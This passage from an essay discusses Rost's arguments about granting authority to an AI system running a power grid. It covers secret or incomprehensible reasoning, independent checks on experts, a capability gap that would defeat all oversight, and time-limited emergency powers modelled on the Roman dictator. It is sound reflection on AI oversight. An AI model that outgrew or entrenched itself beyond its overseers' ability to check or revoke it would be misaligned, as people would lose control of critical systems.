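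David Estlund adds that being an expert doesn't make someone the boss. Rost illustrates this with a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, but could not let it determine a sentence. The program's developer kept its method secret. Rost calls this kind of secrecy "opacity" and distinguishes it from "incomprehensibility", in which people couldn't follow the reasoning even with full access to it.

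The two-day argument about the grid is open to inspection, and a diligent reader can eventually follow it, as with a judge's 200-page opinion. The government could publish each justification after the emergency, have engineers check it, and withdraw the system's authority if the engineers found the justification unsound. The people in the disconnected district would get their reasons, though late. Publishing the justifications would not hold the system accountable if there were so many that nobody checked any of them.

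One objection is that we already obey experts whose reasoning we can't follow. Few voters could assess a central bank's decision on interest rates, yet it affects their mortgages and jobs. Rost answers that other people can check the bankers. Legislators have economists on their staff, and they can see whether inflation is near its target, question the bank's leaders in public and replace them. These checks are fairly independent, so even a bank that explains itself badly may have to answer questions and may lose its leaders. Society as a whole therefore doesn't have to defer blindly, even though individual voters defer to the bank.

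Rost argues that a large enough gap in ability would make all these checks fail together, because each requires somebody who can evaluate the expert's performance. The argument is persuasive but close to true by definition, since Rost calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the checks to work. Whether any AI system will create such a gap is a separate question. For now, engineers and other AI systems can check the grid's AI system, much as staff economists evaluate experts' work for legislators, provided that somebody pays for the checking and the checkers don't depend on the system they are evaluating.

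Rost's closest precedent for granting power urgently is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for no more than six months. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes such successes to limits on the dictator's advantage and to a community that could enforce its expectations. He notes that emergency powers tend to grow when those conditions weaken. The grid system's authority could likewise expire after thirty minutes unless people renewed it. That safeguard would help little if the system had run the network for so long that nobody else still knew how to run it.
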